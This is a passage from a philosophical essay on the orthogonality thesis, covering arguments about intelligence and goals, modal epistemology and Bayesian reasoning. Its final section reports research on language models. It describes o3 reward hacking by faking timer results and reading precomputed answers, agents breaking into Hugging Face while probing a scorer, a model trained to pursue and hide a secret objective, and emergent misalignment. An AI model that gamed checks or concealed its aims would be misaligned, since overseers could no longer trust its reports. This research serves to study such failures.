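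Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, uses this difficulty to argue against orthogonality. More intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies, and goals are most naturally stated in terms of an ontology, so intelligence should affect goals. A goal could be translated exactly if the new theory only added detail to the old one. But relativity does more than add detail to Newton's physics, so an old goal has to change to fit it. One could try to keep the change as small as possible, but that requires choosing how to measure it, and Taylor thinks this choice is more like a preference than something rationality can settle.

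She rejects both the strong form of the thesis and what she calls diagonality, the view that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. She takes a middle position, that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values the same. Her rough guess is that intelligence and values are three degrees from fully convergent, though she admits it is unclear what the number measures. One commenter suggests 60 degrees, so neither figure should be given much weight.

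One of Taylor's other arguments is that an agent with limited intelligence can't calculate well enough to have perfectly consistent preferences, whereas a highly intelligent one should tend towards consistency, because others could exploit any inconsistency through a series of trades. This connects intelligence to the form of an agent's preferences but not to their content, since wanting as many paperclips as possible is perfectly consistent.

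Another argument is that people can't always distinguish an agent's values from its beliefs. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely. Taking an umbrella is worth 8 to an agent in rain and 4 in dry weather, while leaving it at home is worth 0 and 10. The agent takes the umbrella because it has the higher expected value, 6 against 5. A second agent thinks the chance of rain is two thirds but cares half as much about everything that happens in the rain. Its expected values are 4 and 3.33, each two thirds of the first agent's figure, so it takes the umbrella too. The two agents will always make the same choice, even though their beliefs and values differ.

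Taylor doubts that values can be separated from the influence of intelligence, because intelligence changes beliefs. She considers this one of her weaker arguments. In the example, anyone could check the second agent's forecasts against weather records and see that they are wrong. The ambiguity is more serious for beliefs that no evidence can test.

The best reply to the argument from changing concepts comes from a commenter on Taylor's essay, who thinks the weak form of the independence thesis still holds. Even if an agent can't keep a goal it formed with a mistaken picture of what exists, some equally intelligent agent could have a coherent goal based on a realistic one. This would still rule out some goals. An agent that wanted as much phlogiston as possible (the substance that chemists once thought burning things released) could no longer pursue that goal once it understood combustion.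 But a goal that nobody could achieve was never a strong candidate. Taylor also thinks that something like a paperclip maximiser is probably possible.

The strong form is harder to defend. In Yudkowsky's story, aliens pay people for each paperclip, and the people have no special difficulty making them. If a strange new material made it unclear what counts as a paperclip, the people could ask the aliens. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has nobody to ask, so it faces an extra difficulty. That difficulty may be small, because the agent can settle the question however it likes and continue making paperclips.

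### An agent that sets its own aims

Engineers call a robot autonomous if it can work without human guidance. Philosophers usually mean, more demandingly, that an agent decides for itself what its goal or principle will be. Totschnig argues that an AI could be autonomous in the philosophers' sense. Dennis (2020) explains in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* that, on the view Totschnig opposes, an AI will never choose to change its goal, so people who want it to be friendly have to write friendliness into its utility function.

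Totschnig's argument that a goal can change along with an agent's picture of the world resembles de Blanc's. But an agent in de Blanc's corridor tries to preserve its old goal, while a fully autonomous agent could decide that its old goal was bad. No narrow system can do this; AlphaZero, for example, can't choose to score its games differently.

However, Totschnig argues only that a general agent may revise its goal. To refute the orthogonality thesis, he would also have to show that every general agent is fully autonomous and that all such agents reject some of the same goals.

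The Ethics Blog (2022) agrees with Totschnig that the familiar scenarios about fixed goals project today's specialised AI onto general AI, but it suspects that he projects a human self-image onto AI instead. Both criticisms seem fair, because people have only narrow machines and human beings to generalise from, and a general machine might not closely resemble either.

*After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay in the online AI magazine *The Gradient*, takes the more radical position that rational agents don't have final goals at all. On this view, people act rationally by following practices, which are networks of actions, habits, standards and resources that sustain and develop themselves. A mathematician, for example, follows the standards of mathematics and helps to sustain them by doing so, rather than treating proofs as a means to some separate final goal. A reader of the Substack version,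 *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Virtue*, summed up the idea as "promote x x-ingly", as when someone promotes democracy democratically.

AlphaZero has no standards of good play apart from winning, whereas a human player may think that some ways of winning betray the game. If general intelligence required practices with such standards, a mind with only a final goal could not have it, and the thesis that intelligence and goals are independent would describe minds that don't exist.

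But a system that reliably filled the world with paperclips would be just as dangerous even if philosophers denied that it was rational. Practices can also be terrible. Duelling, for example, had elaborate standards of conduct that duellists carefully upheld. Even if an agent can understand the world well only by taking part in practices, those practices don't have to be good.

### Would knowing what is right be enough?

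Before his exchange with Müller and Cannon, Häggström had set out a way in which the orthogonality thesis might fail. Dung reconstructs it as follows:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. These truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

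Philosophers call the first premise moral realism and the third moral internalism. Both views are common among specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 65% of these specialists accepted or leaned towards realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% favoured its opposite, externalism. If the two views were unrelated, roughly 27% of the specialists would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real share is probably lower.

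The argument applies only to agents that make moral judgements. Game-playing programs and protein predictors don't make any, so they are not evidence against it.

Many internalists hold only a weaker view. Some claim that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and others allow that other motives can override moral judgements. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal, or might want to make paperclips more than it wants to act morally. But Dung grants the strong version for the sake of argument and still thinks the conclusion gives no reassurance.

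His reason is that strong internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about how learning about morality will affect someone. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics, give good moral advice, and feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists can accept that such a person could exist. They usually say that she isn't making a genuine moral judgement when she says that killing is wrong. She may be using "wrong" only to report what other people call wrong, or she may not have fully mastered the concept. In the same way, a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, but this wouldn't make it any less dangerous.

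This reply seems right, but it conflicts with the second premise, because a machine that makes no genuine moral judgements doesn't know the moral truths in the full sense. An opponent could say that a real superintelligence would not have this gap. But according to the reply, what the machine lacks is a motive. It could still predict every moral judgement that people would make and find every flaw in their arguments. Insisting that it must also have the motive because it is so intelligent assumes that intelligence brings moral motives with it.

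The argument would work better if its premise were instead that seeing a moral truth clearly motivates any mind, whatever it wanted before. That would be a real hidden connection, and a much stronger claim than internalism as Dung describes it. Its defenders could argue that a superintelligence should not get morality wrong, since nobody expects it to get arithmetic wrong. But mistakes in arithmetic would lead a machine into contradictions or make it fail at its own projects, while wanting only paperclips need not do either.

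### Goals that other agents can see

Häggström's story about the captured paperclip maximiser, which adopts a new goal in return for a huge heap of paperclips, is one case of a more general phenomenon. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an agent will usually want to change its goal only if it expects the change to serve its current goal, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its goal.

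Promises are the simplest example. Suppose Alice's help would bring a paperclip maximiser 10 extra paperclips, and it promises her a reward that would use up 3. Once she has helped, giving her the reward would only lose it 3 paperclips, so it has no reason to keep its promise. Alice foresees this and refuses to help. Now suppose the maximiser visibly rewrites its goal so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 5 paperclips. It will now keep its promise, so Alice will help, and the maximiser will end up 7 paperclips better off.

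Such changes don't always make an agent more honest. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave the castle alone if they know it is strong, destroy it if they know it is weak, and raid only the surrounding fields if they are unsure. If everyone knows the agent cannot lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so its silence reveals that the castle is weak. If a raid does 2 units of damage and destruction does 10, this agent loses 5 on average, while an agent that everyone knows might lie loses only 2.

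A series of sensible changes can also end in disaster by the standard of the original goal. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to both products. They then meet a more powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because the three together could make enough thumbtacks to outweigh the loss of all paperclips under the allies' shared goal. The former paperclip maximiser chose both changes freely, for good reasons at the time, and now wants to eliminate paperclips. It could have protected itself by refusing any later change that was bad by its original standard, but then its first ally would have had less reason to trust it.

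Miller and colleagues describe an environment in which many agents compete for resources they need to survive, any agent that falls slightly behind will die, all have the same technology, and they don't coordinate to limit the competition. Let *p* be the share of its goal that an agent devotes to influencing other agents, for example by being a trustworthy ally. If a higher *p* brings in more resources, an agent that keeps *p* low to care about paperclips will die out. Competition therefore pushes *p* towards 1, much as it pushes the profits of competing firms towards zero, and the surviving agents might all have nearly the same goal.

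AlphaZero also has opponents, but they respond only to its moves. It can't show them its scoring rule or change the rule to win their trust. Even agents that can inspect each other don't always need to change their goals to cooperate. The embedded agents that Meulemans and colleagues studied cooperate with copies of themselves while still seeking only their own reward.

Miller and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of their argument, which is that their examples count against the claim that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, but not against the weaker claim that each combination is possible in some environment. They accept that the orthogonality thesis applies in full when one agent is far more powerful than all the others, because that agent doesn't need anyone's trust. Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible, so one suitable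 environment is enough for each goal. Even in environments with many competing agents, Miller and colleagues' examples often begin with an intelligent agent that wants paperclips, and the competition determines how long it keeps that goal.

### Impossible, or only rare, costly or unstable

Few of the five proposals would rule out any combination of intelligence and goals. Heylighen's would if no agent with a single rigid goal could work out what is relevant in an open-ended world. The claim that seeing a moral truth creates a motive in every mind would also rule some out. The essay on practices would mean that goal-driven agents cannot be rational, which matters for the thesis only if such agents also could not be highly capable. Only a general agent that competently pursued an excluded goal would refute any of these claims, and neither AlphaZero nor BindCraft is such an agent.

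On Dung's reading, Railton's hypothesis implies that highly intelligent agents without moral abilities would be rare. Showell's evidence suggests that general agents with narrow goals would be hard to build, and perhaps impossible in practice. Taylor's argument about concepts implies that some goals bring extra difficulty, which counts against the strong form but is compatible with most of the weak form. Totschnig gives reasons why a goal might not last, as do Miller and colleagues.

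*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues more broadly that goals may be unstable. Among agents that improve themselves and compete in rich environments, goals that directly favour greater intelligence, more options and a better model of the world should have a Darwinian advantage over goals that don't. The essay predicts that if goals converge on anything, it will be the pursuit of intelligence itself, which may not be compatible with human beings. A paperclip maximiser could try to keep up by pursuing the same things as a means to making paperclips. Whether it would fall behind depends on how much it loses by eventually turning resources into paperclips, and on whether it has any serious rivals.

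*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns people who worry about AI not to assume that unfriendly AI is likely just because it is theoretically possible. Critics of the thesis can make the reverse mistake by treating evidence that a combination of intelligence and goals is unlikely or short-lived as proof that it is impossible. The difference matters because developers might deliberately build a combination that would rarely arise by chance, and a goal that competition would eventually eliminate could still guide a very capable agent for a long time.

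## How much should narrow systems change our view of general ones?

The real systems that defenders of the orthogonality thesis can cite are narrow. For a general example, they have to imagine one, such as a superintelligence that cares only about paperclips. Such a system is easy to imagine, but that doesn't show it is possible.

### Transparent iron

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued in "Modal Epistemology" (1998) that people overrate their ability to discover what is possible by imagining it. One of his examples is a thick sheet of solid iron that is transparent to visible light. This seems easy to imagine, for instance by picturing a scientist who accepts a Nobel Prize for inventing it and holds up something that looks like glass.

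Someone who pictures this ceremony has not imagined how light could get through iron. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) explains that the scene fits equally well with scientists staging a joke or fooling the public. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri, in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, quote van Inwagen's view that the scene does not show whether transparent iron is possible. To make progress, one would have to imagine the iron in the kind of detail physicists use to explain superconductivity.

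Stories about paperclip maximisers have a similar gap. They describe the factories, but not how the machine acquired its general abilities, what makes paperclips its final goal, or what happens when it thinks about that goal. An agent that makes paperclips for pay, or one that will lose interest next year, could run the same factories. The gap is equally a problem for people who find it absurd that a superintelligence would care about paperclips, because they leave out the same details.

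The lack of an obvious contradiction in the story is also weak evidence that the story is possible. Van Inwagen imagines a map that marks some uninhabitable islands but doesn't claim to mark them all, so an unmarked island may still be uninhabitable. The précis adds an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. The statement that some prime number is a prime minister entails no formal contradiction, yet no number could be a prime minister.

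Van Inwagen also argues that claims about remote possibilities often come in pairs that cancel out. A dualist can argue that she is not a material thing because she could exist without anything material existing, and a materialist can argue just as plausibly for the opposite conclusion because she could exist without anything immaterial existing. The dispute about orthogonality contains a similar pair. We can imagine a reflective superintelligence that keeps paperclips as its final goal, and we can also imagine that some necessary connection rules out all such minds. On the standard logic of necessity, a connection that could be necessary is necessary, so at least one of these scenarios is impossible, even though imagining it feels no different from imagining the other.

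This scepticism could easily go too far. Van Inwagen accepts that a table could have stood two feet to the left, and that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* (Dohrn, 2019) discusses Heimir Geirsson's objection that these everyday claims would fail the same test, since nobody works out the table's molecular structure in its new position or whom Kennedy's widow would have married. Dohrn is certain about the table but unsure about another of van Inwagen's examples, a naturally purple cow, which would need a purple pigment that cow DNA could encode. He proposes that analogies with familiar cases can entitle us to leave out details.

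Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri also reject van Inwagen's argument as he states it. They think we can sometimes come to know that something is possible by searching at length for a contradiction and finding none. But the search must be thorough, and it gets harder the further the imagined situation is from the actual world, because fewer known facts carry over. They conclude that remote possibilities are hard to know about, but not that they are unknowable.

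By this standard, the paperclip maximiser does better than transparent iron, because the work on tiling agents that Yudkowsky cites formalises part of the story and leaves the choice of utility function open. That work doesn't explain how a mind would get such a goal from training.

### What a similar thing has already done

An actual instance of something shows that it is possible, without our having to rely on imagination. Vallicella's *notes on van inwagen on modal epistemology* gives the example of seeing that a cat has escaped into the garden, which is enough to know that it could escape. Similarly, if someone made a sheet of transparent iron, physicists would know it was possible even if they still had to work out how. AlphaZero's existence likewise shows that a superhuman player can have an aim that people chose, even if nobody understands every detail of its network.

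But an actual instance directly shows only what is possible for things of its own kind. Window glass is both solid and transparent, and that is no reason to think iron could be both. Roca-Royes (2017) proposes in *Similarity and Possibility* that we learn what a thing could do from relevantly similar things that have done it. For instance, people know they could survive a six-hour cardiac arrest because someone else has.

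Wirling (2022), in *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, illustrates the reasoning with horses:

1. Clover, a horse of a certain breed and size, has jumped a 1.3-metre fence.
2. Whatever has happened is possible, so Clover could jump such a fence.
3. Other horses of that breed and size have done it too, so horses of that kind can do it.
4. Joey is a horse of that kind, so Joey could do it, even if he never has.

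Roca-Royes calls Clover an "epistemic counterpart" of Joey. Their shared breed and size are an "epistemic anchor", a feature that makes the inference safe. Whether a feature is an anchor depends on the question. Clover is a mare, so her having a foal wouldn't show that Joey, a stallion, could have one. If no similar horse has ever jumped 2.55 metres, Wirling thinks we should stay agnostic about whether Joey could.

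Purple cows are a harder case. In *Inductive Knowability of the Modal* (2023), Roca-Royes says that some animals are naturally purple, but that they are too distantly related to cows to be much evidence about whether a cow could be, so being an animal is not an anchor. She imagines a world where about 80% of furred mammal species have purple members, as well as members of every colour that cows have. In that world, being a furred mammal would be an anchor, and people could know that a cow might be purple without ever seeing a purple one.

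### Is a Go program similar enough?

We can apply Roca-Royes's account to AI, although she doesn't discuss it. Suppose we want to know whether a general, reflective agent could have an arbitrary final goal, and we have a superhuman Go program as evidence.

| Feature | Go program | General, reflective agent |
|---|---|---|
| Search | looks ahead through possible moves | looks ahead through possible plans |
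| Evaluation | learns which positions are promising | learns which situations are promising |
| Source of its aim | a scoring rule that people chose | training that people chose, if they build it by current methods |
| Model of its world | fixed, because the rules never change | changes as it learns |
| Model of itself | none | includes its own abilities and goals |
| Reflection on goals | none | can ask whether its goals are worth keeping |

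The Go program and a general agent are alike in the first three respects and differ in the other three. The Go program is a reasonable counterpart for judging whether a general agent could search skilfully for means to a strange end, because that skill consists of search and evaluation. But it may be no more informative about whether the agent would still have that end after thinking about it than Clover's foal is about Joey. Most of the proposed hidden connections would also operate in the respects in which the two differ.

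A defender of the thesis could say that these differences are irrelevant because, as Häggström's argument suggests, reflection is just more search if an agent judges possible goals by the goal it already has. But that argument is about how reflection works, and the Go program provides no evidence for it.

Schoonen (2022), in *Possibility, relevant similarity, and structural knowledge*, explains why similarity alone can't settle such disputes. His cat and his pillow are both black and soft, and the pillow is an artefact, but it would be silly to conclude that the cat could be one. Shared features support a conclusion only if they are connected in the right way, often causally, to the feature in question. Schoonen argues that we need to know something about these connections before we can tell which similarities are relevant. Wallner (2023), in *The Problem of Modal Epistemic Friction, Similarity,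 Essence and Induction*, argues that Roca-Royes's account, like its rivals, gives the right answers only to the extent that it draws on knowledge of what is essential to things.

AlphaZero's aim stays the same because its scoring rule is a line of code that no move can change. A general agent would not have this protection if it could rewrite itself, or if its goal had become mixed in with the rest of what it learned.

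In the last three rows, people are much closer to a general agent than the Go program is, but they have many competing drives and a narrow range of final goals. Neither is an example of a general agent with a single final goal outside that range, and combining the two doesn't show that such an agent is possible.

However, researchers can add to this evidence. Roca-Royes points out that some limits on what we can learn in this way come from what the world happens to contain, and that people can reduce them by making new things. Similarly, on Wirling's account, scientists build models to serve as counterparts. For example, epidemiologists simulate a town to find out whether a virus could spread in a certain way. AI researchers could build systems that each add one of the missing features, such as a self-model, and test whether they keep an arbitrary aim. These systems would be like the purple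 mammals in Roca-Royes's imagined world, and building them would be much safer than giving a superintelligence a strange goal.

### An example with numbers

Bayes's rule shows how much each kind of evidence should count. We give each view a starting probability, multiply it by how probable the evidence would be if the view were true, and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose someone starts with these probabilities, which are only for illustration:

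- *Universal connection*, 0.1: competence of any kind requires fitting goals.
- *Late connection*, 0.3: a connection between intelligence and goals appears only in general, reflective agents.
- *Independence*, 0.6: there is no connection at any level.

If intelligence and goals were connected in every system, superhuman systems with arbitrary narrow aims would be impossible, so their probability on that view is 0. For simplicity, suppose their probability is 1 on the other two views. The table shows the result, then two possible outcomes of a later test in which people give a general, reflective system an odd goal and see whether the system keeps it.

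| View | At the start | After the narrow systems | If the general system keeps its odd goal | If it abandons the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal connection | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late connection | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Independence | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.33 |

The narrow systems rule out a universal connection between intelligence and goals, and the other views share its probability in proportion to how likely they already were. Independence is therefore still twice as likely as a late connection. Even ten thousand more game-playing programs wouldn't change that ratio, because both views predict them equally well.

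For the later test, suppose the system has a 0.2 probability of keeping its goal if there is a late connection and 0.8 if there is independence. The first figure is above 0 because the system might be less reflective than it seemed, or the connection might rule out other goals but not this one. The second is below 1 because a system could lose its goal for unrelated reasons, such as a fault in its training. If the goal survives, the weights are 0.33 × 0.2 = 0.067 for a late connection and 0.67 × 0.8 = 0.533 for independence. Dividing each by their sum, 0.6, gives 0.11 and 0.89, so independence is now eight times as likely as a late connection. If the system had abandoned its goal, a late connection would have become twice as likely as independence. One good test of a general system can therefore change the relative probability of these two hypotheses, which no number of narrow systems can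 do.

How much the narrow systems should change someone's view also depends on what kind of connection they expected. If someone starts with a probability of 0.3 for a universal connection and only 0.1 for a late one, the same evidence raises their probability of independence from 0.6 to 0.86. AlphaZero should therefore shock anyone who thought that every very capable system must have sensible goals, but Müller and Cannon can accept it without difficulty.

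### Why would a connection start there?

A defender of independence could object that the example gives too much weight to the idea that intelligence and goals become connected only at high levels of ability. Anyone who holds this view has to explain why the connection begins just beyond the levels we have evidence about. If it could have begun at any level, each level that AI systems reach without showing it should make a connection less likely.

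Suppose there are ten levels of generality between a Nim program and a reflective superintelligence. Someone thinks there is a 0.4 probability that intelligence and goals are connected, and that the connection is equally likely to begin at any of the ten levels. If the first three levels show no connection, the probability that there is one at all falls to 0.28 / 0.88, or about 0.32. If the first nine show none, it falls to about 0.06. On these assumptions, narrow systems are evidence against a connection at higher levels, though the first few are only weak evidence.

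The reply is that the connection isn't equally likely to begin at every level. New properties appear with new capacities. A machine that predicts only the weather can't run into the paradox of predicting its own output and then doing the opposite. An agent can't tamper with its reward signal until it can reach that signal. If a connection depends on an agent's ability to evaluate its own goals, it can only begin at the level where agents can do that. Someone who puts the whole 0.4 on the tenth level therefore has no reason to change that estimate because of what the first nine levels show.

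This reply has some merit, but in both of its examples we can explain why the new property appears when it does. Someone who believes in a late connection needs to explain why it would appear late. If they can't, we can fairly give their view a lower probability at the start, but we shouldn't lower it again every time another chess program succeeds.

Someone who expected intelligence and goals to be connected in every system, and who decided after seeing AlphaZero that the connection begins later, can't justifiably keep their old confidence. This criticism doesn't apply to every view. Moral internalism, for example, has always been a claim only about agents that make moral judgements.

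### Who has to prove what?

Yudkowsky puts the burden of proof on people who deny the thesis, partly because the space of possible minds is so large. Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, answers that this space is "vast, but not arbitrary". There are infinitely many whole numbers, but none of them has two different prime factorisations. He expects that theorems could similarly show that great cognitive power restricts an agent's goals. He adds that the argument from size would equally support the possibility of powerful agents with circular preferences, which prefer apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples. The defenders of the thesis he had spoken to ruled out such agents.

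In his reply to Geraschenko, Yudkowsky agrees that the argument from size would prove too much if it were the whole case. He thinks the argument's purpose is to correct people who start by asking what "AI" will want, as if it were a single species. He leaves the rest of the case to later arguments, especially those about agents that preserve their own goals. Geraschenko accepts that it is unreasonable to expect every AI to want the same thing, but says that people can reject orthogonality without expecting that.

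Geraschenko seems right that the number of possible minds doesn't decide who has to prove what. Anyone who says that no general, reflective agent could keep a paperclip goal has to identify the capacity that rules it out and explain how it does so. Those who think such an agent is possible also need more than a story about factories, such as a worked-out design or a sufficiently similar existing system. The formal models partly provide such a design, while the narrow systems match the kind of system needed less closely. Someone who says only that nobody knows doesn't have to prove anything, but can't then rely on general systems to correct their own goals.

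A late connection between intelligence and goals would make general agents kind only if it favoured the right goals. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano takes seriously the possibility that only some goals are stable in powerful AI systems that reflect on themselves, according to Yudkowsky, who cautions that he may not be quoting Christiano correctly. Goals that are friendly to humans might be among the unstable ones, for example because people can adequately supervise only goals that concern an agent's own sense data. In the numerical example, a late connection has a probability of 0.33 once the evidence from narrow systems is included. The probability of a connection that would make general agents kind must be lower, since some of the 0.33 belongs to connections that would make kindness harder to achieve.

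## What do today's general models add?

As of late 2026, a single AI model can write essays, translate Chinese, draft grant proposals, fix software and explain why a computer system failed. With tools, it can also run long projects like the protein-binder campaign. Developers first trained these large language models on human writing, then trained them to act as assistants and agents. Their abilities are uneven, so whether they have general intelligence is debatable, but they are much closer to it than AlphaZero is.

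Today's general models are also more like a general, reflective agent. Unlike a Go program, a language model can, at least in some form, take in new facts about the world, describe its own abilities, and discuss whether its aims are worth having. This may not be full reflection on goals, since a model can write a thoughtful paragraph about its aims that has no effect on what it does next. Still, these models are a more direct test of the objection that only systems too limited to question an arbitrary aim will keep it.

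### Cheating at tasks they understand

In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which reports how often OpenAI's model o3 hacked the reward on two sets of tasks. On HCAST, which consists mostly of software tasks, o3 did so in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%). On RE-Bench, which consists of open-ended problems in machine learning research, it did so in 39 of 128 runs (30.4%). A likely reason for the difference is that models working on RE-Bench can see the code that calculates their score.

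In one RE-Bench task, a model has to speed up a small program. In one run, o3 wrote code that found and returned the correct answer the scoring program had already worked out. The code also interfered with the timer, so the program appeared extremely fast. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour fitted the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten.

Unlike the CoastRunners boat, o3 could recognise what people wanted from it, but it often did something else. This is a real example of understanding without the matching motivation, which Dung had described as a possibility for a superintelligence. The example is imperfect because o3 gave its verdict when asked directly, and it may not have considered the user's intentions while working.

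It is less clear what o3 was pursuing instead. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested coding models on hard, unseen problems in an environment that did not contain the answers. Nearly every model still looked for them, for example by searching a project's history for the official fix. Gui argues this is a shortcut the models learned in training environments that leaked answers, not a sign of intelligence. Looking for answers that aren't there suggests a habit, but the models also turned to increasingly specialised methods, which looks more like pursuing a goal.

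Rates of reward hacking vary widely between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Opus 4.5 also completed 88.5% of the tasks, so a model can do well on them without cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025), another test of coding models, finds that reward hacking falls as capability rises among Anthropic's reasoning models.

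Other comparisons don't fit that trend, which might otherwise support the view that intelligence improves goals. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compares five models and finds that o3 hacked by far the most, often despite instructions not to. Across three increasingly capable Claude models, reward hacking rose from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7, then fell with Opus 4. Differences in training explain this more easily than differences in intelligence do.

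Reward hacking can also go well beyond the assigned task. OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked.

### Training an odd objective on purpose

Reward hacking is usually an accident. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, deliberately gave a capable Anthropic model a strange objective, which was to do whatever reward models (the networks that score answers in training) rate highly. The researchers proceeded as follows:

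1. They made up 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong.
2. They trained the model on artificial documents that described these biases as real discoveries.
3. They trained it to exploit most of the biases in its answers, but left five out.
4. They trained it not to reveal the objective when users asked about it.

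The model also exploited the biases they had left out, which it had learned about only from the documents. It had therefore learned something more general than a list of habits like adding chocolate to recipes. It used facts learned elsewhere to determine what its aim required in new cases. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three discovered it. The fourth had no access to the model's parameters or training data.

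This comes closest to Dung's step from narrow to general systems, because people chose an arbitrary aim and a broadly capable model learned to pursue it. However, according to *How to train your model organism* (2026), a review of what researchers have measured in models with deliberately implanted behaviours, Marks and colleagues reported how often their model showed the behaviour but not how well it kept its general knowledge or conversational ability. Ideally, researchers would measure both the arbitrary aim and the intelligence in the same model.

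A second limitation is that the researchers didn't ask the model to reconsider its objective. The model also still answered ordinary requests, so its tendency to please reward models may have been one of several, rather than a final goal that governed the rest.

Researchers can also implant sillier preferences. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes models trained to favour Italian dishes whenever food comes up, or to mention submarines whenever the military does. These examples show how arbitrary a trained tendency can be, but a model that keeps mentioning submarines doesn't necessarily have a goal that involves them.

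### Narrow training with broad effects

Other experiments suggest that people can't freely adjust a general model's aims one at a time. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each one, the assistant answered a programming request with insecure code and didn't warn the user. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

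The researchers called this emergent misalignment. They reported in *Nature* in 2026 that some models gave misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases.

Insecure code was not enough to cause the change. In a control experiment, the user explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class, and training on the same code didn't make the model broadly misaligned. The model's later behavior seems to have depended on what kind of assistant would write the code in its training examples, one that secretly harms its users or one that helps a teacher.

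*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model trained on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can become broadly misaligned instead of learning only that task. The researchers trained models to give bad medical advice, and obtained a narrow version by adding a penalty for behaving differently on other subjects. The broad change fitted the training examples better than the narrow one and was less damaged by small disturbances to the model's parameters. It also had more effect on how the model predicted ordinary text.

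In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for narrow solutions in another way, by varying how fast the model learned at different stages of training. They found no strong runs in which a model fitted the training examples equally well but behaved better on other subjects.

One possible explanation is that an intelligent learner looks for the simplest account of its examples, and "be harmful" is simpler than "be harmful only when writing code". Another is that human writing links these kinds of behaviour, because stories and news reports contain many people who are malicious in general and few who are malicious only about computer security. Both could be true, since a learner could find the simple account only if it already had a concept of malice.

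Human data probably explains much of emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces the effect to features inside GPT-4o that correspond to kinds of character, such as a toxic one. In the same paper, training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests increased the activity of one such feature and caused some misaligned behaviour elsewhere. High intelligence doesn't seem to be necessary, because *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

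The effect may also be less robust than these results suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces emergent misalignment but finds that it depends on seemingly minor properties of the training data. At first, a few good examples appeared to realign the misaligned models almost immediately, but this was largely due to differences in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

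Emergent misalignment shows a connection among a model's aims, not between its aims and its intelligence. It complicates Dung's premise about reward functions, because a system may acquire other aims along with the intended one. But it doesn't support the hope that general intelligence brings good aims. GPT-4o remained fluent and could still program, and its knowledge of human beings helped a small amount of bad training make it behave badly on many subjects. Researchers also produced models with only the narrow misalignment, but they had to add a penalty to do it, so the broad change is easier to learn but not inevitable.

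### Preferences that grow alike

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report that more capable language models have more similar preferences, which looks more like a connection between intelligence and goals. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer.

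To summarise the choices, they gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², which measures how much the value fluctuates. The probability that a model prefers outcome x to outcome y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ, the standard normal distribution function, turns any number into a probability. Suppose two outcomes have averages of 1.5 and 0.5, and each has a variance of 0.5. The fraction is (1.5 − 0.5) / √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should choose the first outcome 84% of the time.

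If a model's choices contradicted each other, no set of values would predict them well. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models. The researchers measured capability mainly by scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes produced circular preferences.

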